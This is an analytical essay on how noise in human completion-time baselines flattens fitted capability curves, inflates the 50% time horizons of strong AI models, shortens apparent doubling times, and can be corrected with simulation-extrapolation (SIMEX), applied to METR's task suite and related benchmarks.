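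If completion times are log-normal with a log standard deviation of 0.78, the ordinary mean of a very large number of baselines would be $e^{0.78^2/2} = 1.36$ times the geometric mean. The expected difference is smaller with only three or four baselines per task, at 22% to 26%, which fits the figure of about 25% in Kwa's note for METR. The geometric mean describes a typical person, while the ordinary mean is better for budgeting hours for a long list of tasks.

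### Human times in other benchmarks

Other benchmarks have less timing data than METR's. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repairs, comes with annotators' time estimates in four bands: under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, and over four hours. Kwa and colleagues assigned each band a single time, such as 3.9 minutes for the shortest, and then timed people on six of the repairs. The four from the shortest band took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Their geometric mean is 33 minutes, more than eight times the assigned value, and only one took under 15 minutes. The two repairs from the one-to-four-hour band took between two and three hours, close to the assigned 120 minutes.

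The comparison covers only six repairs and is somewhat unfair to the annotators. They were asked to imagine an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, which METR's baseliners had not done. But a lack of context would produce this pattern, because learning unfamiliar code takes up a much larger share of a short task than of a long one. The error therefore depends on task length, and a single noise figure for the whole benchmark would not show this.

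Some evaluators don't time humans at all. *WeirdML Time Horizons* computes horizons for a machine-learning benchmark from an AI model's estimates of how long the tasks would take a median AI researcher working without AI help. The post contrasts this with RE-Bench, where baseliners could use AI tools, and suggests that such help shortens human times and so lowers horizons. The effect on RE-Bench is less direct because METR fixed the time at eight hours, so AI help raised the scores that people reached, and therefore the pass mark for AI models. Measuring the noise in the AI-estimated times would require timing people on at least some of the tasks.

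Security contests provide real human completion times, since organizers record when the first team solved each challenge. But these times understate how long a typical team would take, and the gap grows with the number of teams. If solving times varied with METR's log standard deviation of 0.78, the best of ten equally qualified teams would need about 30% of the typical time, and the best of 100 about 14%. The same challenge would therefore appear about half as long in the larger contest. Teams also work on several challenges at once, so the recorded time may include hours spent on other challenges. An evaluator using first-solve times would at least need to know how many teams tried each challenge.

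### Planning baselines

Under Barry's figures, the first baselines of a task help most:

| Source of the recorded time | Log standard deviation | 80% of recorded times fall within a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 1.05 | 3.8 |
| One baseline | 0.78 | 2.7 |
| Two baselines | 0.55 | 2.0 |
| Four baselines | 0.39 | 1.6 |

Replacing an estimate with a single baseline removes 45% of the error variance. A second baseline halves the remaining variance, and two more halve it again.

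An evaluator could spend the same effort on new tasks instead. Suppose there are $m$ tasks of about the same length, each with $n$ baselines, and $\sigma_{\text{diff}}$ is the real spread in their difficulty for AI models. The uncertainty about how hard tasks of that length are on average has a variance of roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{diff}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{base}}^2/n}{m}$$

Moss's factor of 4.7 corresponds to a variance of 2.4 for real differences and timing errors together, so we use 2 for $\sigma_{\text{diff}}^2$. Four baselines of one task then give a variance of 2.15, while one baseline on each of four tasks gives 0.65. Tasks differ so much in how hard they are for AI models that knowing one task's length very precisely helps little.

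METR's own results are consistent with this. The upper end of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate with 14 long tasks and 2.3 times with 31. The new tasks help most if their lengths are near the AI model's horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 98% of runs on the 82 tasks under four minutes, and *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out that these tasks provide almost no information about where its success rate falls to 50%.

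However, adding tasks only narrows the interval around the fitted curve. It doesn't undo the flattening, which depends on how noisy each task's time is. If METR had a thousand tasks with only estimated times, it could fit the curve very precisely, but the curve would still be distorted. Besides more tasks, METR needs baselines to reduce the distortion and to measure how much noise remains.

The number of working hours needed looks manageable. One successful baseline for each of the 26 long tasks that lack one would take at least 208 hours if the estimates are right, plus the time spent on failed attempts, compared with 2,529 hours for Kwa and colleagues' original collection of baselines. But paid hours are only part of the expense. One reply to the *bigger boat* post estimated that the incomplete HCAST and RE-Bench baselines took several researcher-years of effort, and predicted that the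 difficulty would grow exponentially with task length. Another commenter noted that fewer people can complete the tasks at all as they get longer. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* counts even two human baselines per task as a serious expense, not including the cost of writing the tasks.

With a limited budget, the best plan is probably to get one baseline for as many long tasks as possible and a second for a random subset. With 20 tasks timed twice, the standard error of $\hat\sigma_{\text{base}}$ would be about 16% of its value, and with 50 it would be 10%. The subset should be random because the tasks people choose to attempt, or manage to finish twice, are probably easier. The time limit also has to be well above the expected length, since a baseliner who must stop after eight hours can't show that a task takes 20 hours.

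Researchers should also write down an estimate for every task before anyone is timed on it, including tasks they intend to baseline. This takes little effort, and comparing the estimates with the measured times shows how far to trust estimates for tasks that nobody will be timed on. The same reply mentions AI judges of difficulty as a possible replacement for human baselines. METR would have to calibrate those judges against human times too, and it has almost no human times for tasks of more than eight hours.

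## Predicting which way the error bends the curve and the trend

Once an evaluator has a figure for the noise in human times, a short calculation gives its effect on a capability curve. Random error makes the curve less certain, and it also makes strong AI models look stronger than they are and weak ones look weaker, which exaggerates progress over time.

An invented task suite can serve as an example. Its true task lengths have a median of 30 minutes and a log standard deviation of 1.8, so 95% of them lie between 53 seconds and 17 hours. Nobody has timed a person on these tasks, so each recorded time is an estimate, whose error has a log standard deviation of 1.05, the figure from Barry's METR note. Every AI model has a slope β of 0.8 against true time. For comparison, Zhao fitted slopes of 1.07 for o3 and 1.11 for GPT-5 on METR's original suite, but on version 1.1 only one of the ten leading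 AI models had a slope above 1. Those fitted slopes already include any flattening from METR's timing errors, so 0.8 is probably a little low.

### Shrinkage and the straight line

Let $x$ be the natural logarithm of a task's true length, and let $w = x + u$ be the natural logarithm of its recorded length, where $u$ is the error. Assume that $x$ is normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and that $u$ is independent of $x$ and normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance $s^2$ for every task.

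Given only $w$, the best guess of $x$ lies on the regression line of $x$ on $w$. The slope of that line is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of $w$. Since $u$ is independent of $x$, the covariance is just $\sigma^2$, and the slope is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+s^2)$, which is the reliability ratio κ. This gives the shrinkage rule:

$$E[x \mid w] = m + \kappa\,(w - m)$$

In the example, κ is 3.24/(3.24 + 1.10), or about 0.75. A task recorded at 24 hours is 48 times as long as the typical 30-minute task. The natural logarithm of 48 is 3.87, and multiplying it by κ gives 2.89, which corresponds to a factor of 18. The typical true length of such a task is therefore 18 times 30 minutes, or nine hours. A task recorded at one minute typically has a true length of a little over two minutes.

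Individual tasks scatter around these values with variance

$$\tau^2 = \sigma^2(1-\kappa)$$

which is 0.82 here. So 80% of the tasks recorded at 24 hours really take between 2.8 and 29 hours, and only about one in seven takes the full 24 hours or more. (An evaluator can also use the shrinkage rule to correct recorded times, but here we need it only to predict what the errors do.)

Attenuation follows in one step. If an average score really changes with log length along the line $a + bx$, the average score at recorded length $w$ is

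$$a + b\,[\,m + \kappa(w-m)\,]$$

This is another straight line, with slope $b\kappa$ instead of $b$. A score that really falls by 10 points for each tenfold increase in length appears to fall by 7.5. The two lines cross at $m$, so the fitted line is accurate for tasks of typical length and less accurate for much shorter or longer ones.

The value of $m$ matters as much as the noise. If the typical task in the suite took four hours instead of 30 minutes, with the same spread and noise, a task recorded at 24 hours would typically take 15 hours rather than nine. The same noise in a researcher's estimates therefore distorts the long end of a suite less when the suite has many long tasks.

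### The logistic curve

METR fits an S-shaped curve, which adds a step to the calculation. The log-odds of success on a task of true log length $x$ are $\beta(\log h - x)$. To get the success rate at a recorded length, we average the curve over the true lengths that tasks with that recorded length might have.

This average has no exact formula, but there is a good approximation. The logistic curve at $z$ differs by less than one percentage point from the cumulative normal curve at $z/1.7$. Averaging a cumulative normal curve over bell-shaped scatter gives another cumulative normal curve, only wider. Converting back, with $1/1.7^2 = 0.346$, gives

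$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} \approx \frac{\beta\,[\,\log h - m - \kappa(w-m)\,]}{\sqrt{1+0.346\,\beta^2\tau^2}}$$

where $P$ is the success rate on tasks of recorded log length $w$. The apparent slope is the coefficient of $w$, without its minus sign:

$$\beta^* = \frac{\beta\kappa}{\sqrt{1+0.346\,\beta^2\tau^2}}$$

The numerator is the same attenuation as for a straight line. Dividing by the square root flattens the curve further, because the average is taken over a curve that levels off at 0% and 100%. In the example, the numerator is 0.60 and the square root is 1.09, so a true slope of 0.80 appears as 0.55. Nguyen and Fithian's refit averages a logistic curve in the same way, by numerical integration, to allow for differences in difficulty among tasks of equal recorded length.

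As a result, noise limits how steep the fitted curve can be. An AI model that completes every task below its horizon and fails every task above it has a true curve that drops vertically. With this much noise, though, its fitted slope would be only about 1.4, and its 50% horizon would appear nearly three times as long as its 80% horizon. A gap between the two horizons is therefore weak evidence that an AI model is unreliable, unless the evaluator knows how accurate the times are.

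The apparent 50% horizon $h^*$ is the recorded length at which the log-odds are zero:

$$\log h^* = m + \frac{\log h - m}{\kappa}$$

Unlike the slope formula, this one doesn't depend on the approximation. The logistic curve is symmetric around 50%, so the AI model succeeds half the time on tasks whose typical true length is $h$, and the shrinkage rule gives the label of those tasks. A true horizon of four hours is eight times the typical task length of 30 minutes. Dividing the logarithm of 8 by κ gives the logarithm of about 16, so the horizon appears to be 8.1 hours. A true horizon of ten minutes, which is below the typical length, appears to be 6.9 minutes.

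Errors in the 50% horizon and in the slope both affect the 80% horizon. For the four-hour AI model, the overestimated 50% horizon raises the 80% horizon and the shallower slope lowers it. The two effects nearly cancel, giving an apparent 80% horizon of 39 minutes against a true one of 42. For the ten-minute AI model, both errors lower the 80% horizon, from a true 106 seconds to an apparent 33. Once the true 50% horizon passes about five hours, its overestimation outweighs the effect of the shallower slope, and the 80% horizon is overestimated too.

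This roughly matches what Barry found when he examined timing noise for METR. The noise raised 50% horizons mainly for the most capable AI models and lowered 80% horizons fairly consistently. The example suggests that noise may not keep lowering 80% horizons as AI models improve, at least on a suite whose longest tasks take 30 hours.

### The same noise as Berkson error

Now suppose the researcher's estimates are already cautious, so that tasks labeled 24 hours take 24 hours on average (on the log scale). The true values scatter around the labels with the same log standard deviation of 1.05. The expected true log length is then $w$, with no shrinkage, so a straight line keeps its slope.

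A logistic curve still flattens, since the square root remains:

$$\beta^* = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{1+0.346\,\beta^2 s^2}}$$

The slope falls from 0.80 to 0.72. The 50% horizon stays at four hours, because tasks labeled four hours are as likely to be longer than that as shorter. The 80% horizon falls to 35 minutes, lower than under classical error, because there is no inflated 50% horizon to offset the shallower slope.

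Whether the errors are classical or Berkson therefore matters most for the 50% horizon of the strongest AI models. The same amount of noise either leaves that horizon about right or doubles it. Real estimates probably contain a mixture of both kinds of error, and METR would need to time people on some of the long tasks to know where its estimates lie between the two.

### What happens to the doubling time

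The formula for the apparent horizon also gives the error in the trend. Each increase in the true log horizon appears larger by a factor of $1/\kappa$, so the apparent doubling time is the true one multiplied by $\kappa$. If AI models' true horizons double every six months, the graph in the example shows them doubling every 4.5 months, and a fourfold improvement over a year appears as 6.4-fold.

| | True value | With classical error | With Berkson error |
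|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Stronger AI model, 50% horizon | 4 hours | 8.1 hours | 4 hours |
| Stronger AI model, 80% horizon | 42 minutes | 39 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Weaker AI model, 50% horizon | 10 minutes | 6.9 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Weaker AI model, 80% horizon | 106 seconds | 33 seconds | 87 seconds |
| Doubling time | 6 months | 4.5 months | 6 months |

Under classical error, a forecaster starting from the four-hour AI model gets both the starting point and the speed wrong. A one-month horizon, which Kwa and colleagues define as 167 working hours, is 32 months away, but a forecaster using the apparent numbers would predict 20.

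The distortion in METR's full suite should be smaller than this. If true task lengths were spread evenly on a log scale from one second to 30 hours, their log standard deviation would be about 3.3, and κ would be 0.91 even if every time were an estimate. The doubling time would then be about 9% too short. This agrees with ErnestScribbler's robustness check, in which the doubling time changed by less than 10%. Timing more people per task also reduces the distortion. With four baselines per task in the invented suite, the four-hour horizon would appear as 4.4 hours and the six-month doubling time as 5.7 months.

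The wide range of task times in METR's suite helps less in measuring how fast recent AI models are improving, because that measurement depends on the long tasks, whose times vary less and are mostly estimates.

### When the noise is worse for long tasks

So far we have assumed that the noise is equal for every task. To drop that assumption, let $g(w)$ be the typical true log length of tasks with recorded log length $w$. If the true lengths scatter symmetrically, the apparent horizon is still the recorded length at which $g(w)$ equals $\log h$. If $g$ rises one for one with $w$ near that length, the graph shows the correct growth rate there. If $g$ rises only 0.75 as fast as $w$, the apparent doubling time is 0.75 times the true one.

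Suppose a suite's labels are accurate up to one hour, but $g$ rises only 0.75 times as fast beyond that. Suppose also that four successive AI models, released a year apart, have true horizons of 15 minutes, one hour, four hours and 16 hours, a steady doubling every six months. The graph would show them at 15 minutes, one hour, 6.3 hours and 40 hours. Growth would appear to accelerate when AI models pass one hour, with the doubling time dropping from six months to 4.5. METR's actual fit would blur this kink, because it draws a single two-parameter curve through all the tasks.

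Errors in the labels of long tasks matter little for weak AI models, which fail those tasks whatever the labels are. With a horizon of 30 minutes and a slope of 0.8, an AI model has a 5% chance of success on a task labeled 20 hours and a 10% chance on one labeled eight hours. Failure is likely under either label, so relabeling the task hardly moves the fitted curve. For an AI model with a 12-hour horizon, the chances are 40% and 58%, so the label matters much more.

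There is some direct evidence for this from 2025. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reproduced METR's trend and then dropped every task with an estimated time, which barely changed the forecasts. With or without those tasks, extrapolating the overall trend had AI models doing month-long tasks before 2030, and extrapolating the trend since GPT-4o gave 2028. It suggested two possible reasons: METR's researchers may have been good at removing bias from their estimates, or the AI models of the time may never have completed most of the estimated tasks. If the second was the main reason, the result no longer applies, because Claude Opus 4.6 had a fitted horizon of about 12 hours and so must complete a fair share of the long tasks.

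Barry's results also fit the second reason. He found that timing noise had no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. As a cruder test, he capped every label at eight hours, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by 10% to 15% and affected older ones less. He concluded that long tasks with wildly overestimated times weren't driving the long horizons. That seems right, but as he acknowledged, the cap doesn't correct a two-hour task labeled as six hours.

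Noise in the task labels could account for the recent acceleration. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, and 172 days when they used only AI models released since 2023 and left out the single-step items. They considered this difference to be within the margin of error. If growth had been steady at 207 days, labels on the longer tasks for which $g$ rose 0.83 times as fast as $w$ would give 172 days. That is a modest amount of noise, though the calculation doesn't show that it occurred.

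The refit by Nguyen and Fithian offers a partial check. Their fitted curve of AI difficulty against recorded human time should flatten where the recorded times are noisy, because errors in the horizontal variable flatten a fitted slope. The only flat stretch they found is between two and 30 minutes, which is some evidence against a large distortion at the long end. This is far from conclusive, because the suite has few long tasks and the true difficulty for AI models could rise faster at long lengths, hiding the flattening. Moss argued in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that the data can't separate different growth paths, even with the recorded times treated as exact.

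### Errors that aren't random

A constant error, such as a doubling of every recorded time, shifts dates but does not change the growth rate. In the example, each AI model appears to reach a given horizon six months too early. Kwa and colleagues relied on this when they argued that, even if their measurements were off by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead within a decade to AI agents that complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. With a doubling time of seven months, a tenfold error shifts a date by just under two years.

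A systematic error that varies with task length is much more harmful. For example, in the same paper, Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, using its annotators' time bands, and got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own suite for AI models released in 2024. The shortest band's assigned time was about eight times too low for the four repairs they timed, while the one-to-four-hour band was about right. The horizons of weak AI models depend on the easy repairs, so they should come out about eight times too low, while those of strong models should not.

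This is close to what happened. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks, a ratio of nearly eight. For o1, the horizons were 51 minutes and 39 minutes. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon therefore grew 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified but only sixfold on METR's tasks. Differences between the tasks may explain part of this, and the factor of eight rests on only four timed repairs. Still, a constant error could not change the growth between two AI models by a factor of ten.

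The error can also make the graph understate growth. If the labels of METR's baselined long tasks are too short, as Kwa and colleagues suspected, $g$ rises faster than $w$ at the long end. This applies only to baselined tasks, which are now a small minority of the long tasks.

### METR's first sensitivity analysis

METR considered random timing error from the start. In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues multiplied each task's length by a random factor drawn from the observed spread of baseline times, then recalculated when AI models would reach a one-month horizon. They repeated this 10,000 times and ran similar tests for the choice of tasks, runs, AI models and fitting options. Their central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. For tasks with at least two baselines, they also tried using only the fastest or only the slowest, and they described their results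 as largely robust to such changes.

These checks were reasonable, but they couldn't reveal most of the problems in this section. The recorded times already contained errors before the checks multiplied them by random noise. Adding more noise shows how much the forecast scatters, but the bias from the original errors remains in all 10,000 repetitions. The added noise was also equally large for short and long tasks. Switching to the fastest or slowest baseline comes close to multiplying every label by a constant factor, which shouldn't affect the trend anyway.

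The omissions mattered less in early 2025 because the strongest AI model in the paper, o3, had a horizon of 110 minutes, well short of the longest tasks. Kwa and colleagues also noted that errors in the horizons of different AI models tend to be correlated, since all the models attempt the same tasks, so they trusted the slope of the trend more than any single horizon. This reasoning works for errors that affect all the models alike, but not for a wrong label on a 20-hour task, which only the strongest models have any chance of completing. Kwa and colleagues cautioned that systematic biases might matter more than the noise they had tested.

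### Can timing error explain a nearly flat curve?

The largest test of attenuation so far, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), covers office work rather than software. It uses 6,648 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of job tasks, with one or two short scenarios written for each. Forty-one language models answered the scenarios, with five answers per scenario, and people with experience in the occupation rated the answers. An answer counted as a success if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits.

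Across 60,845 evaluations, the log-odds of success fell by 0.27 for each tenfold increase in the time the task takes a human. When Mertens and colleagues fitted METR's data, they got 1.08. Starting from a 60% success rate, a task ten times longer has a 53% success rate with the first slope and 34% with the second. (Both figures are per tenfold increase and apparently pool all the AI models, so they aren't comparable with the 0.8 in the example above. In the same units as that slope, they are 0.12 and 0.47.)

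The difference affects what people should expect from AI progress. With a steep curve, tasks of a given length go from nearly impossible to nearly certain within a short time. With a flat one, success rates rise gradually on tasks of all lengths, which Mertens and colleagues call a rising tide. Because noisy durations would flatten a steep curve, they simulated the effect. They assumed a true slope of −1.08, added random multiplicative error to the durations and refitted the curve, repeating this 1,000 times for each amount of error. The slope flattened to −0.27 only when the median error reached a factor of 5.5. They considered that much error implausible and concluded that measurement error was unlikely to explain the gap, though it might cause some flattening.

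The simulation seems to overstate how large the errors must be. It apparently treats the reported durations as the true ones and adds noise to them. The 10th and 90th percentiles of the reported durations are half an hour and 25 hours, which implies a log standard deviation of about 1.5. Using that as the spread of true lengths in the formula for $\beta^*$ gives a required median error of 5.5, exactly the simulation's result. But the reported durations already include the workers' errors, so the true durations must be less spread out than the reported ones. If we instead use 1.5 as the total spread, including error, the required error has a log standard deviation of 1.3, or a median of about 2.4.

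An error of 2.4 is plausible for these data. METR's researchers had more information, and their estimates had a median error of about 2.0. In the survey, a single worker reported each duration after reading a description of roughly 150 words, and no one checked it against a timed attempt. In all but 0.6% of the data, the worker gave the duration after reading the AI answers. This could add a different kind of error if a good answer makes a task seem quicker than it is. That error would link short durations with success and make the curve steeper, so it can't explain why the curve is flat.

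Differences between job families are a better argument that noise doesn't explain the whole gap. If it did, the true log durations would have a variance of only about 0.6, and 80% of tasks would really take between one and seven and a half hours. Yet average reported durations in the survey's 22 job families range from 1.3 hours in healthcare support to 21.3 in architecture and engineering, and random errors largely cancel in averages over hundreds of reports. The logarithms of these averages, weighted by the number of evaluations, already have a variance of about 0.6. That would leave nothing for differences between tasks within a job family, and it is hard to believe that those tasks are all equally long. The calculation is rough, since a few very long tasks can pull up an average and people in one line of work might all exaggerate.

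Some attenuation is very likely, though. When Mertens and colleagues compared tasks only within the same occupation, the slope shrank from −0.24 to −0.17. Classical error would have this effect, because a comparison within an occupation removes real differences in duration between occupations but keeps all of the noise. The slope could also have shrunk because occupations with longer tasks are harder for AI for unrelated reasons.

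A middle estimate assumes that the workers' reports are as noisy as METR's estimates, with a log standard deviation of 1.05. κ is then about 0.53 and the corrected slope is −0.51. This is almost twice as steep as the published slope but still less than half as steep as METR's, which would itself become steeper after correction. If the workers mostly gave a typical duration for that kind of task, the error would be closer to Berkson error and would flatten the slope far less. Berkson error of the same size would flatten even METR's pooled slope by only 4%, because it has little effect on a logistic curve this shallow.

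Noise in the ratings could explain some of the remaining gap. Random error in the outcome doesn't bias the slope of a straight-line fit, but it flattens a logistic one. If raters wrongly accepted 10% of bad answers and wrongly rejected 10% of good ones, the slope near a 50% success rate would fall by a fifth. METR's automatic scoring should have less of this problem. Mertens and colleagues think the nature of the tasks may matter more, since METR's are relatively deterministic software and research problems. They also tested whether METR's very short tasks were responsible, but leaving those out only changed METR's slope from −1.08 to −0.99.

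Mertens and colleagues found that the task duration at which AI models reach a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. By the same rule for doubling times, the true figure would be about five months if κ is 0.53. They prefer to measure progress by the rise in success rates, because on a nearly flat curve even a tiny improvement corresponds to a huge increase in duration. This is sensible whatever the cause of the flatness. They could find out how much of the flatness comes from timing error by asking a second worker to report durations for a random sample of the same scenarios.

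## Correcting by adding noise and extrapolating back

In the invented task suite, a one-line formula removes the effect of timing error. Given an apparent horizon of 8.1 hours, a typical task of 30 minutes and a reliability ratio of 0.75, it returns the true horizon of four hours. The formula doesn't fit METR's real suite, because the noise differs from task to task and the true lengths don't follow a bell curve. Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) can be used instead. Since evaluators can't remove the errors from the recorded times, they add more error, measure how far the horizon moves, and extrapolate back to estimate the horizon without error.

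Cook and Stefanski (1994), in *Simulation-Extrapolation Estimation in Parametric Measurement Error Models*, designed the method for cases where the error variance is "known or at least well estimated". The method requires only a statistical model that a computer can refit many times, not a formula for the bias.

### The procedure

Let $w_i$ be the logarithm of task $i$'s recorded time and $s_i^2$ the variance of its error. To correct a 50% horizon, an evaluator does the following:

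1. Fit the capability curve to the recorded times as usual and note the horizon.
2. Choose several levels of added noise, $\lambda$. The usual ones are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.
3. At each level, make a noisier copy of the data by replacing every $w_i$ with $w_i + \sqrt{\lambda}\,s_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is a fresh random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Leave the AI model's successes and failures as they are.
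4. Refit the capability curve to the copy. Repeat this with many copies and average the horizons at each level.
5. Fit a simple curve to the averages, with $\lambda$ on the horizontal axis. This is the extrapolation curve.
6. Read off its value at $\lambda = -1$.

The variances of independent errors add, so a copy at level $\lambda$ has a total error variance of $(1+\lambda)s_i^2$. This is double the original variance at $\lambda = 1$ and would be zero at $\lambda = -1$. Noise can't have a negative variance, so $\lambda = -1$ can't be simulated, and the corrected value must always be extrapolated from the simulated points.

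*The simulation extrapolation method for fitting generalized linear models* (Hardin, Schmiediche and Carroll, 2003) describes software that makes 50 copies per noise level by default. It can use the median of the copies instead of the mean, so that one failed fit doesn't distort the result. Stefanski and Cook (1993), in *Simulation-Extrapolation*, first chose noise levels from 0 to 2 to show the effect of doubling or tripling the error variance. They found no better range in later simulations and took this as a sign that the choice isn't critical.

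### Choosing the extrapolation curve

The choice of extrapolation curve can matter a great deal. Take the AI model with a true horizon of four hours in the invented suite, where $m$ is the mean log length of the tasks, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the true log lengths and $s^2$ the error variance. With added noise, its apparent horizon satisfies

$$\log h^*(\lambda) = m + (\log h - m)\left[1 + (1+\lambda)\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}\right]$$

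This gives 8.1 hours without added noise, then 11.6, 16.5, 23.5 and 33.4 hours at the four usual levels. The apparent slope falls from 0.55 to 0.48, 0.42, 0.37 and 0.34. Fitting three kinds of curve to these points gives very different corrections:

| Extrapolation | 50% horizon | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −6.4 hours | 0.64 |
| Quadratic | 8.7 hours | 0.73 |
| Exponential | 4.0 hours | 0.69 |
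| *True value* | *4.0 hours* | *0.80* |

The straight line gives an impossible value for the horizon. The quadratic turns upward again before it reaches $\lambda = -1$, so the corrected horizon is longer than the uncorrected one. The exponential is exactly right because, under the formula, the logarithm of the horizon is linear in $\lambda$. Stefanski and Cook work through a different problem with the same property and note that most analysts would discover it by plotting the points.

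None of the three curves recovers the slope. A rational curve, $a + b/(c+\lambda)$, gives 0.80, but Hardin and colleagues warn that fitting it is often numerically unstable, and their software defaults to the quadratic. In one of their simulated examples, two coefficients with true values of 3 and 4 were estimated at 2.04 and 2.95 without correction, and at 2.76 and 3.89 with it. The correction typically falls a little short because the true curve usually bends more sharply as $\lambda$ approaches −1, while a quadratic bends at a constant rate. Stefanski and Cook accept a little undercorrection, since a fuller correction also makes the estimate more variable.

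A curve that fits the simulated points well can still extrapolate poorly. In the invented suite, the quadratic passes within 0.002 of all five slopes but misses the true slope by 0.07. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) points out that SIMEX depends on the right extrapolation curve, whose form is known for simple linear regression. For a horizon, the exponential is at least a sensible first choice.

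### METR's correction

In his note for METR, Barry applied SIMEX to version 1.1 of the task suite. He set the variance of the noise in log time according to the source of each recorded time: zero for single-step items, $0.78^2/n$ for tasks with $n$ successful baselines, and $1.05^2$ for tasks with only an estimate.

He made 200 noisier datasets at each level and fitted

$$\frac{h(\lambda)}{h(0)} = e^{b\lambda}$$

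where $h(0)$ is the uncorrected horizon. The corrected horizon is then $h(0)\,e^{-b}$. This extrapolation curve has a single adjustable number, $b$, so it can't turn upward as the quadratic did, but it can't adapt to a different shape either.

For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction lowered the 50% horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. The 36% reduction corresponds to a $b$ of about 0.45, so adding the same amount of noise again lengthened the 50% horizon by roughly 57% on average.

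The individual datasets varied widely around that average. When Barry added about as much noise as he thought the data already contained, the 95% range ran from no change to a 150% increase in the horizon. METR's recorded times contain one particular set of errors, and SIMEX removes only the average effect of errors of that size. The right correction is zero if the actual errors had no effect, and a 60% reduction if they inflated the horizon by 150%. Barry also gives a range of zero to a 60% reduction for the leading AI models' 50% horizons, with a best guess of about 30%. For 80% horizons, he guesses an increase of about 20% and can't rule out anything from zero to 50%.

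Barry calculated corrected values but no ranges for the other AI models, because the computation was heavy. The 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5 barely changed, while 80% horizons mostly rose.

#### Private tasks and other curves

Descriptions and solutions are public for 34 of the 228 tasks, including all five RE-Bench tasks. Excluding these 34 tasks lowers Claude Opus 4.6's uncorrected 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because it does so well on RE-Bench. It always succeeded on one RE-Bench task that Opus 4.5 never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry treats the high scores as apparently legitimate. Applying the noise correction to the private tasks alone gives a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the published figure.

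Barry also repeated the correction with other curves. One was a logistic curve with a ceiling of 99.5%, to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Another was a Weibull curve, which comes from survival analysis and treats a failure like a death. A third used the same slope for every AI model. The last was a local regression, which has no fixed overall shape and fits a separate line around each task length, using the nearest half of the data. His corrected horizons for Opus 4.6, with the change from the uncorrected value, were:

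| Curve | All tasks, 50% | All tasks, 80% | Private tasks, 50% | Private tasks, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 7h 38m (−36%) | 1h 16m (+9%) | 5h 20m (−26%) | 1h 1m (+19%) |
| Logistic with ceiling | 7h 4m (−37%) | 1h 25m (+11%) | 5h 9m (−26%) | 1h 11m (+22%) |
| Logistic, shared slope | 7h 51m (−6%) | 1h 30m (−6%) | 5h 36m (−3%) | 1h 3m (−3%) |
| Weibull | 6h 49m (−39%) | 1h 14m (+9%) | 5h 13m (−30%) | 1h 7m (+20%) |
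| Local regression | failed | 1h 23m (+23%) | failed | 1h 7m (+22%) |

The local regression failed at 50% because, with added noise, some of its fitted curves never fell that low. Opus 4.6 succeeds on a fair share of the longest tasks, and noise moves some easier tasks to the long end, which raises the apparent success rate there. A logistic curve keeps falling past the longest label and so always reaches 50% somewhere, but a local regression has no data to fit there. Dropping the failed fits would bias the average downward, since they imply the longest horizons. Counting each failure as "longer than the longest task" and taking the median would work if fewer than half the fits failed.

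#### Capping long tasks at eight hours

Barry's cruder check, which capped labels at eight hours, lowered recent AI models' 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%. Some horizons stayed above eight hours even though no task in the capped data was labeled longer than that. But a cap shortens the longest labels whether or not they are wrong, and it leaves errors in the shorter tasks' labels uncorrected, while SIMEX takes those errors into account. The cap's smaller effect is therefore no reason to think that SIMEX overcorrects.

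### Why a shared slope needs so little correction

With a shared slope, the correction was only 6%. Barry doesn't explain this, but the equations behind the fit suggest a reason. When METR fits a separate logistic curve to each AI model, the best-fitting horizon and slope satisfy two conditions:

$$\sum_i \omega_i\,(Y_i - p_i) = 0, \qquad \sum_i \omega_i\,(Y_i - p_i)\log t_i = 0$$

Here $Y_i$ is the observed success rate on task $i$, $p_i$ is the predicted one, $t_i$ is the recorded time and $\omega_i$ is the task's weight. The first condition requires the predicted successes to add up to the actual number. Random errors in the times hardly affect this total, because some tasks look longer and others shorter. The second condition depends on *which* tasks the AI model completes. Noise weakens the link between length and success, so the fitted slope becomes shallower.

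For an AI model near the edge of the suite, a shallower slope widens the gap between its 50% and 80% horizons. Suppose a model succeeds 60% of the time on eight-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.84, its 50% horizon is 13 hours and its 80% horizon is 2.5 hours. With a slope of 0.59, they are 16 hours and 1.5 hours.

When all AI models share a slope, the second condition applies only to their pooled results. Noise in the long tasks then affects the slope much less, because most of the AI models have shorter horizons and their results are more informative about shorter tasks. The slope then depends mainly on the first condition, which noise barely affects. The results fit this explanation. With a shared slope, the correction changed the 80% and 50% horizons by the same percentage, and since the ratio between them depends only on the slope, the slope stayed about the same.

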